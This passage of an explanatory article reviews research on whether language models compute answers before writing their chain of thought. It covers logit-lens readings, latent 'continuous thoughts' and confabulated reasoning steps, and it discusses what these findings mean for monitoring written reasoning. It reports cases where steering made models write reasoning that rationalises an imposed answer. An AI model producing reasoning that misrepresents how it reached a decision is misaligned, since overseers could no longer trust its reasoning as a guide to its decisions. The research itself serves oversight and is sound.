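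A prime number such as 41 has no such inputs, so the answer depends on the whole history. With prime numbers, accuracy fell sharply and even the last intermediate value stopped being readable. Liang and Pan found the same contrast in a task without arithmetic, in which the model applies a series of lookup tables. On long problems, the last intermediate value was readable only when some tables merged different states.

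These results show that the lens alone can't explain why a step is missing. On long problems with 50, the model can succeed without tracking every step, whereas with 41, the steps are missing because the model has largely failed to learn the task.

### The same pattern without the mechanism

A readable step can be equally ambiguous. In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) tested whether the patterns that earlier researchers had found in continuous thoughts come from the thoughts. They trained versions of GPT-2 on two tasks. The arithmetic task consists of school maths word problems. In the graph-hopping task, the model must follow a chain of linked statements in the prompt to find which of them leads to the target.

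The most important comparison model has the same format and training stages as Coconut but replaces the continuous thoughts with fixed *pause tokens*. Training adjusts these tokens, but the model never feeds a hidden state back into its first layer. Another is a version of Coconut trained on a mixture of stages instead of taking them in order. The comparisons also include plain GPT-2 and a version of it trained to write out its reasoning.

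Earlier researchers argued that Coconut solves graph-hopping tasks by exploring several paths at once and gradually settling on the right one. Their evidence was that the probability of the right next step grows from thought to thought. Aswal and colleagues reproduced this pattern in Coconut but also found it in the pause-token model. The pattern reversed in the version with mixed stages, which, unlike the pause-token model, feeds its hidden states back in as input. The growing probability therefore seems to depend more on the order of training than on the continuous thoughts.

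CODI was claimed to use its thoughts as a scratchpad for arithmetic, because the logit lens finds intermediate results in them. These readings aren't specific to CODI. The lens found intermediate results more often in the pause-token model, and CODI's characteristic alternation between steps also appeared in Coconut and in the model trained on written reasoning. The readings aren't just accidents, though, since plain GPT-2 scored near zero.

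The researchers then removed the thoughts when testing the trained models. Each cell gives the accuracy with the thoughts, then without them.

| GPT-2 version | Graph-hopping | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% / 97.8% | 35.7% / 7.7% |
| Coconut, mixed stages | 96.0% / 91.8% | 30.8% / 39.1% |
| CODI | 80.0% / 80.0% | 41.8% / 25.6% |
| Pause tokens | 95.4% / 95.6% | 26.4% / 21.4% |

On graph-hopping, removing the thoughts made almost no difference except in the mixed version, so Coconut doesn't need its supposed search through several paths to answer correctly. The thoughts could still have contributed when present, with another route taking over when they were removed. To check this, the researchers changed the question and put back the thoughts from the original question, but this did almost nothing to restore the original answer. Greatly amplifying certain directions in the thoughts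 changed some answers, so the thoughts can influence the output, but they seem to have little effect at their normal strength.

In arithmetic, by contrast, Coconut and CODI lost much of their accuracy without the latent thoughts, and restoring the original thoughts after changing the question brought the model's output much closer to the original output. The mixed version, however, improved without the thoughts. It had also trained on stages with more written reasoning, so it may have written out its steps instead.

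In a repeat of the experiment with Llama 3.2 1B, CODI's alternating pattern disappeared, but removing the thoughts still lowered its arithmetic accuracy from 44.6 to 23.5 percent. A model can therefore depend on its thoughts without showing the pattern. The pattern can also appear in a model that lacks the mechanism supposed to produce it.

### Choosing a comparison model

Shuffling the readings, as Brauer and colleagues did, can rule out chance matches, but it couldn't have exposed the problem with CODI, because the pause-token model's readings also match the steps of its own questions. To attribute a pattern to a mechanism, researchers need a comparison model that lacks the mechanism and is otherwise as similar as possible.

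In the filler experiments, the run without dots served as the comparison. The same intermediate values appeared in the same order by layer, so the dots are unlikely to have introduced a new way of solving the equations. For CODI's two-hop problems, the obvious comparison is a model with pause tokens. That model might well show the intermediate value too, since the value is readable before the first continuous thought.

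The same approach would work for linked facts. Researchers could invent a song, its performer and the performer's spouse, then train two models to recall who performed the song and to memorise the answer to the two-hop question. Only one model would also learn whom the performer married. The other would have no second fact to retrieve, so it could only repeat the memorised answer. If the logit lens showed the performer before the spouse in both models, that order wouldn't be evidence of a second hop.

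## Is the answer already decodable before the model writes its reasoning?

A model that can combine facts without writing out the steps may have the answer before it starts to explain it. If asked to reason step by step about the spouse of the performer of "Imagine", it might find Yoko Ono while processing the question, then write a sentence about John Lennon that it didn't need. This matters to people who read a model's chain of thought to check how it reached a decision. Balesni and colleagues studied two-hop questions partly to learn how much of their reasoning models have to write down.

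### "Canberra" before "Australia"

Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, tested this on Gemma-3-4B-it, a small open model from Google with 34 layers. One prompt states that the Sydney Opera House is in a country, asks for that country's capital and tells the model to think step by step. "Canberra" was the top word at the question mark from layer 25 onward with the Jacobian lens, and from layer 27 with the logit lens. The model wrote "Australia" only later, in its reasoning, so the hidden state at the question mark couldn't depend on it. The researchers chose a landmark outside the capital so that the lens couldn't just be picking up the landmark's city.

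The researchers repeated the test on 400 questions, 100 of each of four types, and kept the 258 that the model answered correctly. They counted an answer as readable in advance if it was the lens's top word at any layer of any token before the reasoning began. With so many layers and tokens, an answer could meet this criterion by chance, so they also counted how often a plausible wrong answer met it, such as Lisbon instead of Madrid.

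| Type of question | Correct answers | Readable, logit lens | Readable, Jacobian lens | Wrong answer readable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval (one fact) | 80 | 89% | 92% | at most 5% |
| Multi-hop (two facts) | 44 | 39% | 43% | at most 5% |
| Serial (deduction, tracking changes) | 73 | 53% | 63% | at most 5% |
| Ordering (arranging objects from clues) | 61 | 7% | 5% | 16–20% |

The answer was readable before the model wrote its reasoning on 43 percent of multi-hop questions, less than half the rate for single facts. The sample was only 44 questions, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 30 to 58 percent. On the other questions, the model may have needed to write the bridge entity first, or the lens may have missed the answer. On ordering puzzles, the right answer was readable no more often than the wrong one, so the model probably worked it out while writing.

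Serial questions take several steps, yet their answers were readable more often than those of multi-hop questions. Serial answers may be easier to guess, since they are often a truth value or something named in the prompt. The wrong-answer control can't rule out guessing, because the researchers kept only questions with correct final answers. If a model guessed "True" or "False" at random on 100 questions and always wrote reasoning that ended in its guess, about 50 final answers would be correct, and the early word would be right in all of those. The control would look perfect even though the model had worked out nothing in advance. To detect this, researchers would have to include the questions the model got wrong.

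### A finished result, a guess or a shortcut

An early "Canberra" has at least three possible explanations:

- **A completed computation.** While processing the question, the model went from the Opera House to Australia and from Australia to Canberra.
- **A guess.** The model has a provisional answer, which the written steps can confirm or replace.
- **A shortcut.** The model has a direct link from the Opera House to Canberra that skips Australia.

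These can overlap, since a shortcut can supply the guess. The multi-hop questions ask for facts about the country where a celebrity was born. Shortcuts are a serious possibility here because questions of this form, like those in Compositional Celebrities, allow many of them.

In another experiment, Zahedi and colleagues asked the model to name a country's capital, without written reasoning, from a prompt that mentioned another city in that country. In 77 percent of the questions the model answered correctly, the capital became readable at the last token no later than the country did, as we would expect if the model took a shortcut that skipped the country. But when the researchers replaced the country with another one in the hidden state at the city's name, the model gave the new country's capital in 98 percent of cases. The model can therefore reach the capital through the country even when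 the order of the readings suggests a shortcut. Whether it usually does is less certain, because the researchers inserted the new country at four times the strength of the old one.

They made no such edits in the step-by-step test, so that test doesn't show whether the model used the early "Canberra" when it gave its final answer. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, intervened on early answers. They tested five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on questions with two possible answers, such as whether a sentence about sport is plausible. For each model, they averaged the hidden states just before the reasoning, separately for questions it went on to answer "yes" and "no", then subtracted the "no" average from the "yes" average.

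The resulting direction predicted the final answers to new questions. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.81 to 1.00 on three tasks, but only 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction, where written reasoning helped most. When the researchers pushed the hidden states along this direction during the reasoning, the answer often flipped. Sometimes the written reasoning changed to fit the new answer, as when a model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In other cases, the model stated true premises and then drew a conclusion that didn't follow.

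This suggests that an early answer can shape the reasoning that is supposed to support it. But the researchers also changed the hidden states at the tokens where the model gives its final answer, so part of the effect may come from pushing that answer directly towards "yes" or "no".

### Following the answer from step to step

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, looked for the answer while the model was writing its reasoning. (They are a different group from those cited earlier as Li and colleagues.) They split the reasoning of nine open models on seven benchmarks into steps and applied the logit lens at the end of each step. They counted the model as committed to the correct answer if the lens gave that answer a probability above 0.3, then checked whether the answer had already appeared in the text.

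Suppose a model writes five steps and names the answer in the fifth, while the lens probability passes 0.3 at the third. The two measures agree at steps 1, 2 and 5 and disagree at steps 3 and 4, so the alignment is 60 percent. Alignment averaged 61.9 percent over all models and benchmarks, but ranged from 4 percent for Qwen2.5-32B on a planning task called ProsQA to 92 percent for a 7-billion-parameter model on general-knowledge questions.

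The researchers classified 58.0 percent of the mismatches as *confabulated steps* and concluded that models typically settle on an answer, then keep writing plausible reasoning that no longer affects it. However, they counted any mismatch where the probability changed by less than 0.02, whether or not the model had already settled on an answer. If a model mentions the correct option early while the lens probability stays near 0.01, the steps that follow also count. About 85 percent of the confabulated steps came from responses in which the lens had not found the answer at least two steps before the text gave it. A closer analysis of 1,704 confabulated steps fits the researchers' description much better, since the average probability was 0.85 and the committed answer never changed. The 58 percent figure is a poor estimate of how often models write reasoning after reaching the answer.

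Li and colleagues checked the logit lens against Patchscopes on 8,864 steps, and the two methods agreed on 75.6 percent of them at middle layers. In nearly all the remaining cases, only Patchscopes found the answer, so the researchers consider the logit lens conservative. But some of the extra answers may be false positives from Patchscopes' second run. The agreement rate also counts steps where neither method found anything, which may be common at middle layers. If the extra answers are real, the models committed earlier than the lens suggests. Alignment would then be lower at steps before the text gives the answer and higher at later steps.

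To test whether the confabulated steps matter, the researchers stopped the reasoning at one of them and made the model answer. Accuracy was 7.8 percentage points higher than when they stopped at a random step. This comparison favours their conclusion because they chose the confabulated step at which the correct answer was most probable. In a fairer test, they replaced the text of such a step with text from another question. Accuracy fell by only 0.2 points, compared with about 2 points when they replaced other steps. The text of confabulated steps therefore seems to matter less, though neither effect is large.

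On logical deduction puzzles, stopping at a confabulated step gave 8 points higher accuracy than stopping at a nearby step. The ordering questions are the same kind of puzzle, and Zahedi and colleagues found almost no decodable answers to them before the reasoning. The two results are compatible because a model can need its first written steps without needing its last ones. On harder mathematics and science questions, accuracy was almost the same whether the reasoning stopped at a confabulated step or a nearby one.

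A classifier applied to hidden states during the reasoning may also detect only the word the model is about to write. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) examined hidden states of Qwen3.5-4B just before it named a candidate that it later rejected. A trained classifier identified that candidate in 96.6 percent of cases. A second classifier, trained to find the final answer in the same states, was right in only 22.1 percent, close to the 18.6 percent expected by chance. By contrast, when Qwen3-8B answered multiple-choice knowledge questions, the final answer was decodable even before the model had mentioned any option. The two experiments differed in task, model, positions examined and type of classifier, so they don't show which of these caused the opposite results.

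In much larger models too, how early the answer can be decoded depends on the type of question. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. On easy recall questions, they could decode the final answer long before a monitor reading the text could identify it. They found more genuine reasoning on difficult multi-hop science questions. Stopping generation once the decoded answer was clear saved up to 80 percent of the tokens on the easy benchmark and 30 percent on the hard one, with similar accuracy.

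### Changing a written step

Intervening on the written steps shows more directly whether the model uses them. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, 2026) tested two Qwen3 models on chains of two to six lookups. The facts were in the prompt and linked invented words, so the models couldn't have memorised any shortcuts. The models had to write each intermediate word before the answer.

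1. The researchers changed one fact in a separate run, so that one step produced a different word.
2. They saved the hidden states at the tokens of that word, at one layer.
3. They inserted these states into the original run, at the same layer, where the model had written the original word.
4. They checked whether the model now gave the answer that follows from the replacement. The original prompt contained the facts needed to reach it.

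In Qwen3-4B, patching layer 8 changed the answer as predicted in 76.9 percent of cases, compared with 11.3 percent for inserting the states at random positions. The rate was about the same for two hops as for six. In the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, it fell from 68 percent on two hops to 30 percent on six, so its written steps had less influence on longer chains.

The usual, simpler test of whether a model relies on its reasoning is to edit a written step and let the model continue. On Qwen3-4B, this changed the answer as predicted in 88.2 percent of cases. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates how much the computation depends on written steps. But part of the gap between editing and patching may come from an incomplete patch, because the original word remains in the layers below layer 8, where later tokens can still draw on it. Even patching the underlying fact in the prompt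 changed only 83 percent of answers.

For this task, the results are strong evidence that the steps do more than report a finished answer. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion for multi-step arithmetic in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*. They found that models computed the intermediate and final answers while writing their reasoning.

However, a model can follow a changed step even if it didn't need the original one. When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning behind correct answers with an ellipsis, at most 20 percent of the answers changed in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task. The models could mostly answer questions about historical anachronisms without reasoning, but substituting misleading reasoning still changed more than half the answers in every model.

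### What this means for monitoring written reasoning

A correct sentence about Australia doesn't show that the model used Australia to find Canberra, and the model may have computed a step that is missing from the text. People who monitor written reasoning should therefore be most careful with decisions simple enough for a model to make before it writes anything. Long chains of dependent steps are better suited to monitoring because the model is more likely to need the text.

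Models differ in which reasoning steps they can do without writing them down. Most of these experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters, and newer models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete much longer tasks without written reasoning. So a test on Gemma-3-4B-it can't show which steps a current frontier model still has to write down.

Written reasoning can still be useful when the answer is decodable early. On ProsQA, the models almost never answered correctly without written reasoning but did so more than 94 percent of the time with it, even though alignment on this task was below 37 percent. Later steps can also correct an early guess. Boppana and colleagues found that backtracking and sudden realisations occurred almost only in responses where the decoded answer shifted strongly, which suggests that these behaviours reflect real uncertainty.

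An early answer is also not evidence of deception. A model prompted to think step by step will write out the steps even when it can name the capital of Australia without them.
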